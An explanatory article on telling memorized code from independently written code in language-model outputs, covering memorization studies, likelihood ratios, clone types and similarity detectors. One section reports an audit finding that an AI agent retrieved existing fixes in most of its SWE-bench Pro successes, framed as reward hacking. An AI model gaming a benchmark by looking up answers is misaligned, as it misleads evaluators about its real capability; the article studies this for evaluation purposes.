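# Telling memorized code from convergent solutions in AI model outputs

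## How a model can arrive at code that already exists

Large language models sometimes write code that matches code a person published earlier. The match may be memorized code, which the model can reproduce exactly or nearly because its training data contained it. It may instead be a convergent solution, which matches because there are few reasonable ways to write code that solves the problem. The two can be identical character for character, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the matching text.

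Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that averages a list of numbers and receives this:

```python
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

Many public files probably contain those three lines, and students who never opened those files have probably written them too. Suppose another user asks for a function that retries a failed network request. The model writes forty lines that wait 1,370 milliseconds between attempts and include the comment "don't lower this, the Lisbon server falls over". A public project contains the same forty lines, including the number and the comment.

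Nearly everything in the averaging function is a forced part, meaning that the task or the language requires it. An average is a sum divided by a count, and Python's names for those operations are `sum` and `len`. The 1,370 milliseconds and the remark about Lisbon are free choices, because the function would have worked just as well with a different number and a different remark.

### How public code gets into a model

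A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers collect text and split it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The training procedure feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

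A good part of that text is code. Meta's Llama 3 devoted roughly 17% of more than 15 trillion training tokens to it, and DeepSeek-Coder, a model built for programming, 87% of 2 trillion, according to Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*

Generation uses the same next-token prediction as training, but the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a small program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some systems always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), while others add some randomness, so one prompt can yield several different programs. After `return total /`, the token `len` is very likely to come next, whether the training data included this exact function or just a lot of Python. The process does not label a token as coming from one particular file or from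 patterns across millions of files.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), a paper on copyright, distinguishes memorization, regurgitation and extraction. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it to. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended. A model can therefore hold memorized code that no prompt has yet brought out, so tests that rely on prompting give a lower bound on how much it has memorized.

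Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) ran an extraction test of this sort in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*. They took passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 whose endings one code model could already complete. They then gave a range of models a shorter lead-in to the same passages. A model with 16 billion weights did best, completing 47% of them. Because the passages had already passed one extraction test, this result shows that code models can recite but is very weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that models memorized licence texts far more than any other kind of snippet. They also memorized documentation, data structures and some unique code, mostly as near rather than exact copies.

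Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that regurgitation implies memorization. Their leading example is an image model that, given only a woman's name, produced a nearly identical copy of a photograph in its training data. So many other pictures would have suited the prompt that coincidence is not a serious explanation. The argument is convincing for the photograph and for the forty lines with Lisbon in them. It does not work for the averaging function, which can be written in so few ways that a model may match a training file without having drawn on it.

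A model can complete a text word for word even when its training data contained no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences of ordinary text that a model could complete verbatim from their first halves. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted passages that partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of these completions seem to have come from near-duplicates and fragments that the exact filter missed, and the rest from patterns simple enough to continue without a copy, such as counting. Exposure therefore has to mean the presence of the code or a near copy in the training data, and a search for only the exact text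 will miss many relevant cases.

### Recall, lookup and derivation

A model can arrive at existing code by recalling it from its weights, looking it up while it works, or deriving it from the requirements. Lookup is a recent addition, because early code models could consult only the prompt. Current agents can also run commands, read project files and browse the web.

Coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading, show the lookup route most clearly. In the widely used SWE-bench, released in 2023, each task starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives the report and the project as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing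 else broke. The benchmark keeps the human programmer's fix as the reference solution, known as the gold patch, but a model can pass without matching it.

A human has already fixed each of these bugs, so the gold patch is usually somewhere an agent can reach. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the auditor judged the model to have retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

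If 63% of the successes came from lookup, then lookup accounted for about 55 points of the original score, yet closing that route lowered the score by only 14 points. So the model could evidently pass many of the same tasks another way, and that it looked up an answer does not show that it needed to. The rerun does not show whether the model derived those other solutions or recalled them.

Lookup is the easiest route to rule out. A transcript shows what the agent opened, and an evaluator can seal the environment beforehand. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI describes doing this by blocking network access and removing project history later than the original report. A sealed environment doesn't stop the model from reproducing code memorized in its weights.

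Recall and derivation are much harder to tell apart, partly because the boundary between them is not sharp. Maveli and colleagues place a third category, retrieval, between them. A model recites when it reproduces a near-verbatim sequence from a training example. It retrieves when it rebuilds a correct implementation from information stored in its weights during training, perhaps in wording that no training file contains. It synthesizes when it reasons from the problem statement to logic it has not seen in that form. They argue that retrieval is the right description for textbook methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths through a network, because thousands of public projects include an implementation.

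Their evidence is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. They gave 15 fairly small models 599 problems built on 77 well-known algorithms, and the models passed 41.2% overall. On the same algorithm, pass rates dropped by more than ten points when the network was given as a matrix instead of a list of connections. The drop could mean that the models were leaning on familiar implementations, or that the matrix version is harder to get right.

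One answer often mixes the routes. OpenAI describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose hidden tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly require. The model GPT-5.2 wrote in its working notes that such a parameter was perhaps added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", and solved the task. The name came from training. The surrounding code may have come from training too, or the model may have worked it out once it had the name.

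Mixing also happens within a single passage. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, separate passages that a model repeats because the training data held many copies from passages that it reconstructs by continuing a pattern. For example, a model can perfectly reproduce a table of codes that increases by one on each line without ever having seen it. They found reconstruction more common in code than in prose. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training a model on data into which they had inserted chosen sequences, and found that even verbatim recitation relies heavily on the model's general language ability. If they are right, the model has no separate store of copied text for an auditor to inspect.

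### Weighing a match

Memorized and independently written code look similar, so an investigator has to estimate how strongly a given match supports memorization. Forensic scientists face the same problem with fibres and fingerprints, and their standard tool is the likelihood ratio. For code, this is how many times more probable the match is if the model memorized the code than if it wrote it independently.

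$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{memorized})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{written independently})}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The following numbers for the two functions above are invented. If a model that has memorized the averaging function would output it 90% of the time, and a model writing independently would write the same three lines 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If the figures for the retry function are 50% and one in 10,000, the ratio is 5,000.

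The odds that a function was memorized are the ratio multiplied by the odds that seemed right before anyone saw the match. If one in ten functions of this kind is memorized, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The averaging function's ratio of 1.5 moves them to 1.5 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. The retry function's ratio of 5,000 moves them to about 556 to 1. But if the public project appeared only after the model's training ended, the starting odds would be more like one in a million. Even a ratio of 5,000 would then leave memorization at about 1 in 200. It would be wiser to check whether the agent had web access, because the ratio compares only memorization and convergence and doesn't cover the possibility that the agent looked the code up.

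Treating a large likelihood ratio as the final odds is a known mistake in courtrooms, called the prosecutor's fallacy. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, works through a murder case in which police found a zipper pull in the suspect's yard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. The ratio came to 101, but a manufacturer had made five million such zippers, so the odds that this one came from the jacket were about 1 in 5 million before any other evidence. To compute the ratio, Cuellar also had to guess how many non-matching zippers were around. The ratio for code has the same weakness, because its denominator is how often someone who never saw the original would write the same thing, and usually nobody has counted.

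*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on a particular collection of Python functions with a reference model, an earlier version of the same model from before that training. Given the opening of each function, the exposed model completed 1.6% of them almost verbatim, and the reference model completed 1.2%. The ratio is about 1.3, so a near-verbatim match picked at random from that collection is very weak evidence that the model trained on that particular file. However, this ratio is an average over boilerplate and unusual functions, and the reference model may have trained on near copies from elsewhere. The ratio would be far higher for a function containing a distinctive, arbitrary detail.

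The ratio also depends on what counts as a match. Researchers sort similar code into four clone types, from exact copies to programs that only behave alike. A looser standard makes coincidental matches more likely.

### Who needs the answer

Benchmark auditors need to tell memorized code from convergent solutions because a recalled gold patch earns the same score as a derived one. They worry about contamination, a model's exposure to a benchmark's problems or solutions before the test. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks.

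Two of its examples resemble the opening pair. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line gold patch that makes a login function return early if the username or password is missing. Many programmers would write a guard like that, but the case is strong because the prompt contained only a task number and a fragment of the description, which mentioned the username but not the password. The model supplied the class, the method and the password check. Claude Opus 4.5, asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, recited a code comment word for word. A model would not derive a comment's exact wording from the task, but the gold patch deletes this comment, which was in Astropy's public source before the fix. The recitation is therefore firm evidence of exposure to the source and much weaker evidence of exposure to the solution.

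Comparing models raises a related problem, because exposure can differ between them. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from a specification, measured what share of each model's 12-token sequences also occurred in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. Forced parts alone can hardly explain a gap that size, since every model faced the same tasks. But high overlap was far from guaranteeing that the code passed, so it would be a mistake to subtract those tasks from a model's score as though recall had solved them.

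Licence holders want to know whether the model copied their code. Much public code carries a copyleft licence such as the GPL, which lets others reuse the code only if they release their own source on the same terms. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that this puts users of coding assistants at legal risk in some jurisdictions, since a programmer who accepts a regurgitated function may breach a licence without ever having seen it. For licence holders, whether the copy came from the weights or a web page matters much less than whether the matching part could have been written differently. Under copyright's merger doctrine, expression is not protected when there are only one or a few ways to express an idea.

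## Four kinds of code similarity and how tools detect them

A model's output may match a published file character for character, or only in what it does when run. Software researchers call any pair of similar code fragments clones, whether or not anyone copied, and sort them into four types. The definitions below follow *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020), which lists copy and paste, repeated coding styles and the limitations of programming languages among the causes of clones.

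### One function and its clones

This Python function checks whether a word reads the same backwards. It compares the first letter with the last and works inward.

```python
def is_palindrome(word):
    left = 0
    right = len(word) - 1
    while left < right:
        if word[left] != word[right]:
            return False
        left += 1
        right -= 1
    return True
```

A Type 1 clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

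```python
def is_palindrome(word):
    # start at both ends and move inward
    left  = 0
    right = len(word)-1

    while left<right:
        if word[left]!=word[right]:
            return False    # mismatch
        left  += 1
        right -= 1
    return True
```

A Type 2 clone can also have different names and different literals, which are numbers or pieces of text written directly into the code:

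```python
def mirrored(text):
    i = 0
    j = len(text) - 1
    while i < j:
        if text[i] != text[j]:
            return False
        i += 1
        j -= 1
    return True
```

Type 2 clones must have the same structure, but they can behave differently. If the second line read `i = 1`, the function would still be a Type 2 clone, even though it would start by comparing the second letter with the last and would no longer detect palindromes.

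In a Type 3 clone, somebody has added, removed or changed whole statements. Here one line is new:

```python
def is_palindrome(word):
    word = word.lower()
    left = 0
    right = len(word) - 1
    # the remaining lines are the same as in the original
```

This version accepts "Level". The original rejects it, because a capital L and a small l are different characters.

A Type 4 clone looks different and does the same thing:

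```python
def is_palindrome(word):
    return word == word[::-1]
```

In Python, `word[::-1]` is the word written backwards. This version has no loop or counters, but it gives the same answer as the original for every word.

### Where the definitions are loose

Svajlenko and Roy call Types 1 and 2 well defined and Types 3 and 4 "fuzzy". Researchers haven't agreed on how many statements can change before code no longer counts as a Type 3 clone, so they choose their own thresholds. In *Investigating Training Data Detection in AI Coders*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the share of lines left unchanged and tried thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The palindrome function with the extra line scores 0.9, since nine of its ten lines are original.

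The missing limit also leaves the border with Type 4 unclear. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) notes that a Type 4 clone is supposed to look different, but the usual definitions don't specify how different. A heavily edited copy that still works could therefore go in either category.

Researchers disagree more seriously about what two pieces of code must have in common to count as a Type 4 pair. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul trace the type to a 1993 definition by Carter and others, which required identical functionality and allowed that the second programmer might not know the first function existed. A 2009 definition by Roy and others required the same computation in a different syntactic form. Svajlenko and Roy accept "the same or similar functionality" and leave open whether two sorting methods, bubble sort and merge sort, count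 as clones of each other. Some researchers do count such pairs. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026), a study of code for blockchain contracts, reports a "different algorithm" label in 16% of its validated Type 4 cases.

The looser reading can be very broad. For BigCloneBench, a widely used collection of Java clones, human judges decided whether a method performed a given task, such as copying a file. A method could qualify even if it also did unrelated things. The qualifying methods were then paired automatically, so two methods could count as clones because each copied a file at some point.

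Tools can only approximate the stricter reading, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. This follows from Rice's theorem in computability theory. The stricter reading is still the one to use for questions of origin, because programs with broadly similar purposes are too common to suggest a shared origin.

### Matching text and tokens: MOSS and JPlag

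MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity) is a plagiarism-detection service that has been online since 1997 and is used mostly for programming courses. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes how it works. MOSS first deletes spaces and replaces every variable name with the same symbol, which removes differences that a copier could easily introduce. It then hashes every run of *k* consecutive characters, called a k-gram, into a number. Identical k-grams always get the same number, and different ones almost never do.

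Storing all those numbers would take more room than the files themselves, so MOSS keeps a selection, called fingerprints. It selects them by winnowing, which means sliding a window over the sequence, *w* numbers at a time, and saving the smallest number in each window. If there is a tie, the basic version of winnowing saves the rightmost.

Take the lines `left += 1` and `right -= 1` from the palindrome function. Without spaces, and with V for each name, they become `V+=1V-=1`. If *k* is 3, this gives six k-grams, to which the following invented hashes belong:

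```
k-gram   V+=   +=1   =1V   1V-   V-=   -=1
hash      41    17    63    28    55    36
```

If *w* is 4, the windows are (41, 17, 63, 28), (17, 63, 28, 55) and (63, 28, 55, 36). Their smallest members are 17, 17 and 28, so MOSS saves 17 and 28.

Now suppose another program contains `steps *= 2`, `low += 1` and `high -= 1`, which become `V*=2V+=1V-=1`. Its hashes are 72, 90, 22 and 84, followed by the same six as before. The minimums of its seven windows are 22, 22, 17, 17, 17, 17 and 28. Both programs have the fingerprints 17 and 28, so MOSS finds the overlap even though it starts four characters later in the second program. A simpler rule that saves every third hash would have missed the overlap, because it would have kept 41 and 28 from the first program and 72, 84, 63 and 36 from the second.

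Winnowing always catches part of any shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which is six in this example. A run that long fills a whole window in both files, and identical windows have the same smallest number.

A smaller *k* lets through more coincidental matches. With *k* at 3, the fragment `+=1` would link a huge number of unrelated programs. Schleimer and colleagues report from informal trials that at one value of *k* the matches are mostly copying, while at an only slightly smaller value obvious false alarms appear in large numbers. They used a *k* of 50 characters in their experiments on web pages. An instructor can also give MOSS the code that everyone in the class received, and MOSS discards any match with it. That works for a course, but nobody has a complete list of the boilerplate on GitHub.

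JPlag, another plagiarism detector, compares programs using tokens that describe what each part of a program does. (These are not the tokens a language model reads.) As Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002) explain in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, JPlag ignores spacing, comments and names, and turns each program into a sequence such as "begin method, assign, begin while". It then covers as much of one sequence as it can with runs from the other. To do this, it finds the longest run the two share, marks those tokens as used, and repeats the search on what is left, ignoring runs below a minimum length.

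With a simplified set of tokens, the original palindrome function becomes these 13:

```
DEF ASSIGN ASSIGN CALL WHILE IF RETURN END-IF
ASSIGN ASSIGN END-WHILE RETURN END-DEF
```

The version with `word = word.lower()` has 15, because the new line adds an `ASSIGN` and a `CALL` after `DEF`. The longest common run starts at `left = 0` and continues to the end of the function, for 12 tokens. JPlag's minimum in 2002 was 9, so the run counts. The leftovers are too short. The similarity is twice the number of covered tokens divided by the combined length:

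$$\text{sim} = \frac{2 \times 12}{13 + 15} \approx 0.86$$

The one-line version produces only `DEF RETURN END-DEF` and scores zero.

The position of an edit can matter more than its size. Suppose somebody adds `print(left, right)` just before `left += 1`. The new line splits the common run into runs of 8 and 5 tokens. Both are below the minimum, so the score drops to zero. If the minimum were 5, both runs would count and the score would be 26/27, or 96%. An inserted line affects the scores of longer programs less, because it usually leaves long runs on either side.

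Both tools discard information that would help to identify memorized code. JPlag's tokens for the retry function with the Lisbon comment would include neither the comment nor the 1,370 milliseconds. This makes sense for catching students who rename variables and delete comments to hide copying. But a model that reproduces a memorized file may leave its names, numbers and comments intact, so an auditor would want a tool that keeps them.

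### Comparing trees and data flow

Code has a nested structure, which a parser can represent as an abstract syntax tree rather than a flat sequence of tokens. In the tree for `total / len(values)`, the division is at the top. One branch holds `total`, and the other holds a function call with `len` and `values` beneath it.

CodeBLEU, introduced by Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) in *CodeBLEU*, combines such trees with other evidence. It is the weighted average of four scores:

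- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is based on the share of short token runs in one program that also occur in the other, with a penalty if the first program is too short.
- A second version of that score gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.
- The tree score is the share of the reference program's subtrees that turn up in the other program, ignoring names.
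- The data-flow score does the same for links between variables, where each link records which variable a value came from.

In one worked example, a candidate function has a wrong type, a renamed variable, an altered constant and a missing bracket. Its two token scores are 75.43 and 74.91. It matches 13 of 21 subtrees, for a score of 61.90, and two of three data-flow links, for a score of 66.67. Weighting the four scores equally gives a CodeBLEU score of 69.73.

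Comparing data flow can reveal a difference that barely affects the other three scores. Ren and colleagues compare two functions meant to compute an average, one ending in `return x` and the other in `return y`. The functions return different values, but they score 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and their syntax trees match perfectly.

A variant called CrystalBLEU first deletes the token runs that are most frequent across a collection of programs. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, explain that this reduces scores inflated by templates and boilerplate. The deletion roughly adjusts for code that the task forces, but it can miss forced code that is rare, because an uncommon task can constrain its code as tightly as a common one.

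Tree edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other. *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* (Song, Lothritz, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called TSED, which divides the distance by the size of the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. In a simplified tree, `total / len(values)` has five nodes and `total / count` has three. Turning the first into the second takes two deletions and one renaming, so the similarity is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. If an earlier line had set `count = len(values)`, the two expressions would give identical results despite the low score. *Code Roulette* (2025), which used TSED to measure how much a model's code changes with the wording of the prompt, warns about this limitation and adds that code with similar trees can behave differently.

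### Comparing meaning and behaviour

Type 4 clones may share no text or structure, so a detector needs some other way to compare them. One option is an embedding model, a neural network that converts a piece of code into a long list of numbers. Training aims to give related pieces similar lists. The detector then computes the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

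The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. This comparison is fast, but it measures relatedness rather than equivalence. Ebrahim and Joy cite earlier work in which embedding-based measures performed poorly when a small edit changed what a program does. Replacing `!=` with `==` in the palindrome function makes it reject "level" and accept "ab", but the embedding model's input is almost unchanged.

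The direct approach is to run both programs on the same inputs. Real functions rarely run on their own, because they call other files, databases and web services. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave the job to a coding agent. For each function the agent:

1. builds an environment in which the function runs, with stand-ins for outside services;
2. writes ten sets of inputs, including any files or settings that the function reads;
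3. runs the training function and the model's version on each set;
4. compares everything observable, including return values, errors, printed text, changed objects and calls to the stand-ins.

The score is the share of inputs on which everything agrees, and functions that score 0.8 or more count as equivalent. The test is valid only if at least eight inputs work, they exercise at least 80% of the original's lines, and they produce at least two different outcomes. About 90% of functions gave a conclusive result. The average time per function ranged from two minutes in Python to five in Rust.

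A passing score still depends on the inputs. If one of ten test words is "Level" and the rest are lower case, the original palindrome function and the version with `lower()` agree on nine and count as equivalent. Meeus and colleagues chose 0.8 to tolerate small differences, such as one version raising an error where the other returns 0.0. This tolerance also lets some unrelated functions pass. If a function only returns true or false, and an unrelated function agrees with it on half of all inputs, the two will match on at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time.

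A method that takes less work is to show both pieces of code to a language model and ask for a similarity score between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues tested such prompts on GPT, and Meeus and colleagues found that a model judge was the best substitute for execution among the methods they compared. Because the judge doesn't run the code, its score is a prediction about behaviour and can miss differences that an execution test would expose.

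### What a match of each type can say about origin

Ebrahim and Joy use a different, six-level scale that describes what a plagiarist did to a program, from editing the comments to rewriting its decision logic. Using that scale means assuming the code was copied. The clone types describe only how two programs resemble each other, and how strongly that resemblance suggests memorization depends on how likely it would be without memorization.

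A Type 1 match can be worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence of memorization. The three-line averaging function is a Type 1 clone of code in countless files, and a recited retry function is a Type 1 clone of code in the file it came from. Removing the Lisbon comment wouldn't change the classification, because Type 1 disregards comments.

Names and literals are worth checking in Type 2 matches, even though the definition ignores them. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, asked two AI assistants for code and for links, then judged whether the code probably came from the linked pages. They considered linked code an unlikely source if it matched in structure but had quite different names or literals. They therefore added a second measure that compares names and literals, which were also what their human annotators relied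 on most. This comparison is useful when the model chose the names itself, but less so when the user's prompt supplied them, because the model could then reproduce a memorized structure with the user's names.

Bifolco and colleagues also had to remove trivial snippets, which could match by chance because there was essentially only one way to do the task. Of 278 requests, 103 produced only trivial snippets from one assistant, and 105 did from the other. Two annotators judging the same snippet agreed on whether it was trivial 80% of the time, so even to people reading the code, it is not obvious which parts the task forced and which the programmer chose freely.

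Type 3 matches raise the same problem on a larger scale. Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on a permutation-multiplying exercise, with programs averaging 43 lines, because they expected independent answers to look alike. The best baseline is a same-task control, a program that somebody wrote for the same purpose without seeing the original. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing a suspect program only with unrelated ones "credits to the original what the task itself imposes".

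Type 4 is different in kind because correctness alone can produce it. If a task is fully specified, meaning that it fixes the right output for every input, any two correct solutions are functionally identical and are therefore Type 4 clones under the 1993 definition. Under the later definitions, they are Type 4 clones if they look different and clones of a closer type if they look alike. The solutions are functionally identical whether one author copied from the other, both copied from a textbook, or neither had seen any solution.

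A correct solution matches the original's behaviour with probability 1 whether or not the model memorized it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the match doesn't change the odds of memorization. For example, if an execution test finds that a model's palindrome checker is equivalent to one on GitHub, that shows only that both work.

Correctness can itself be evidence of exposure. If a model would solve a problem 1% of the time without exposure and 90% of the time with it, a correct answer is 90 times as likely with exposure as without. But this evidence comes from the problem's difficulty. The answer's resemblance to a particular solution adds nothing, since every correct answer has it. Estimating the 1% also requires knowing what the model could do without exposure, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

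### When the prompt leaves the behaviour open

The argument fails when the prompt does not determine the behaviour. Suppose a company's code contains this function:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, tier):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    if tier == "gold":
        return min(2 * days_late, 19)
    return min(5 * days_late, 85)
```

A model sees only the first line and writes:

```python
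def late_fee(days_late, tier):
    rate, cap = {"gold": (2, 19)}.get(tier, (5, 85))
    return 0 if days_late <= 3 else min(cap, rate * days_late)
```

After the first line, the two versions have little structure in common, and a token-based tool would probably report a low score. But they charge the same fee in every case. For a ten-day delay, both charge a gold customer 19 and anyone else 50. The first line doesn't imply the three days of grace, the rates or the caps, so a programmer who had never seen the company's rules would have had to guess five numbers. If each guess had an independent one-in-ten chance of being right, the chance of getting all five would be one in 100,000. If a model that had memorized the function would reproduce its rules half the time, the match is 50,000 times as likely with memorization as with guessing.

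If the prompt includes the fee schedule, the ratio falls to about 1, even though the code and the match are unchanged, because any competent programmer would produce the same fees.

Meeus and colleagues built their test around such functions. They used a language model to select functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, and withheld each function's description from the prompt. In one example, the open model OLMo-3-32B wrote a completion that scored only 0.26 out of 1 on BLEU against the training function but matched its behaviour on 80% of the inputs, because it had reproduced the same hard-coded logic in a different structure. The reference model, which had not yet trained on that data, matched on none of the inputs.

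This inference depends on the reference model. The prompts also included up to 250 tokens of preceding text, which could have revealed some of the rules. Other rules may be missing from the prompt but widely known, like a country's sales tax rate, so a model could supply them without having trained on that function. Hints in the prompt and common knowledge would tend to help the reference model too. Meeus and colleagues therefore counted a function as memorized in this way only if its BLEU score was below 0.75, the exposed model matched its behaviour, and the reference model did not.

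## How accurate the detectors are

A similarity tool produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more real matches but also raises more false alarms. The true positive rate, which clone researchers call recall, is the share of real matches that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-matches that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real matches, and it depends on both the detector and how common real matches are.

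Published accuracy figures for the same kind of tool range from perfect to poor. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers used as non-matches.

### Thirty tools on ten programs

Early comparisons relied on a person to decide what was a clone. *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools* (Bellon, Koschke and colleagues, 2007) tested six detectors on eight large C and Java programs, and one of its authors judged the output. *A Comparison of Code Similarity Analysers* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Clark, 2018) avoided the need for a judge by using clones made for the test. It used ten short Java programs, such as a bubble sort and a Tower of Hanoi game, and nine altered versions of each. Software made the alterations by renaming variables, swapping one kind of loop for another and, in most cases, compiling the program and then decompiling it, which means reconstructing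 source code from the compiled program. Two files counted as a match only if they were versions of the same program. The 100 files gave 10,000 comparisons, including 1,000 matches.

The researchers tested 30 tools and techniques, from JPlag to file-compression programs, under every combination of settings in a chosen range. For each tool they kept the combination with the best F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some general text-comparison methods did about as well on the heavily altered programs as tools built for code. The specialised tools did better than the general ones on a second collection of 259 Java files that shared pieces of boilerplate. When the researchers compiled and decompiled every altered program before comparing, three tools made no errors. According to *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* (2023), the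 token-based detector CCFinderX came first on heavily altered code and JPlag came first on code with local changes.

These scores are closer to upper limits than to predictions of performance on new code, because each tool used the settings that worked best on the test data. The best settings for one collection did poorly on another. Counting each file as a match for itself also raises the scores. Of the 453 matches in the boilerplate collection, 259 are files compared with themselves, and the rest are 97 pairs counted in both directions. A program that recognised only identical files would have a recall of 57%, perfect precision and an F-score of 0.73.

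Scale is also a problem when searching training data. *Measuring Code Similarity in Large-scaled Code Corpora*, another evaluation of 30 analysers, reports that the specialised tools handle local projects but fail to find similar code in very large collections.

### BigCloneBench and its labels

BigCloneBench is far larger than these collections, with about 8.9 million matching pairs of Java methods built from 43 tasks. The methods in 95% of those pairs are less than 50% similar by the benchmark's measure. Its creators meant it for testing conventional clone detectors, but many researchers have used these weakly similar pairs to train and test detectors of Type 4 clones. That is a problem because nobody checked the automatically generated pairs.

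Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew a random sample of 406 weakly similar pairs of methods covering all 43 tasks. Each of them judged independently whether the two methods in a pair had the same main purpose. They estimate that 93.9% of weakly similar pairs do not. Of 211 pairs in which both methods were labelled as copying a file, they confirmed ten. Some methods didn't perform their labelled task at all. One method labelled as transposing a matrix computes distances between points, and another generates a random graph.

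The estimate depends on requiring clones to have the same *main* purpose, and the judges had criticised the benchmark before. But they disagreed on only 42 pairs, and counting all 42 as clones would still leave 84.4% mislabelled. They estimate that the bad labels could affect results in 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed.

A detector can score well on BigCloneBench anyway. The released version has 8,584,153 matches and only 279,032 non-matches, so a program that calls every pair a match gets an F-score of 0.98. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also cite a 2022 experiment in which a simple linear model did well just by comparing the names in the code. A detector that relies on names would probably fail on functions whose names are unlike those it trained on. An F-score above 0.9 on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise equivalent behaviour.

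### Why unrelated code is an easy test

The same researchers ran seven embedding models on BigCloneBench and on six collections with better labels. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on BigCloneBench and at least 0.94 on the other six. All seven scored 1.00 on the altered Java programs from 2018.

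The non-matches in that collection are pairs like a linked list and a magic-square generator, so a detector only has to identify what each program is for. Most of the other collections come from programming contests. In those, two solutions count as a match if they are for the same problem and as a non-match otherwise.

The contest convention is backwards for questions about memorization, because it counts a detector as correct when it matches two solutions to the same problem, even if the contestants wrote them independently. An auditor needs a detector that can separate a copy from a same-task control, and a perfect score on contest data doesn't show that a detector can do this.

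Conventional detectors match independent solutions less often, since they compare text and structure. *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* applied such detectors to contest programs in Java and C. No pair had similar complete files, and fewer than 16% of pairs were similar in any part. This is reassuring for whole contest programs, but short functions have far fewer ways to differ.

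### Language models as detectors

In *Improving Accuracy of LLM-based Code Clone Detection Using Functionally Equivalent Methods*, Inoue and Higo asked language models for a yes-or-no verdict on 219 pairs of Java methods. The pairs came from a collection whose creator found methods that passed each other's tests and then read them to check whether they were equivalent. Of the 219 pairs, 129 were equivalent and 90 weren't. The non-equivalent pairs are mostly near misses, because their methods also passed each other's tests.

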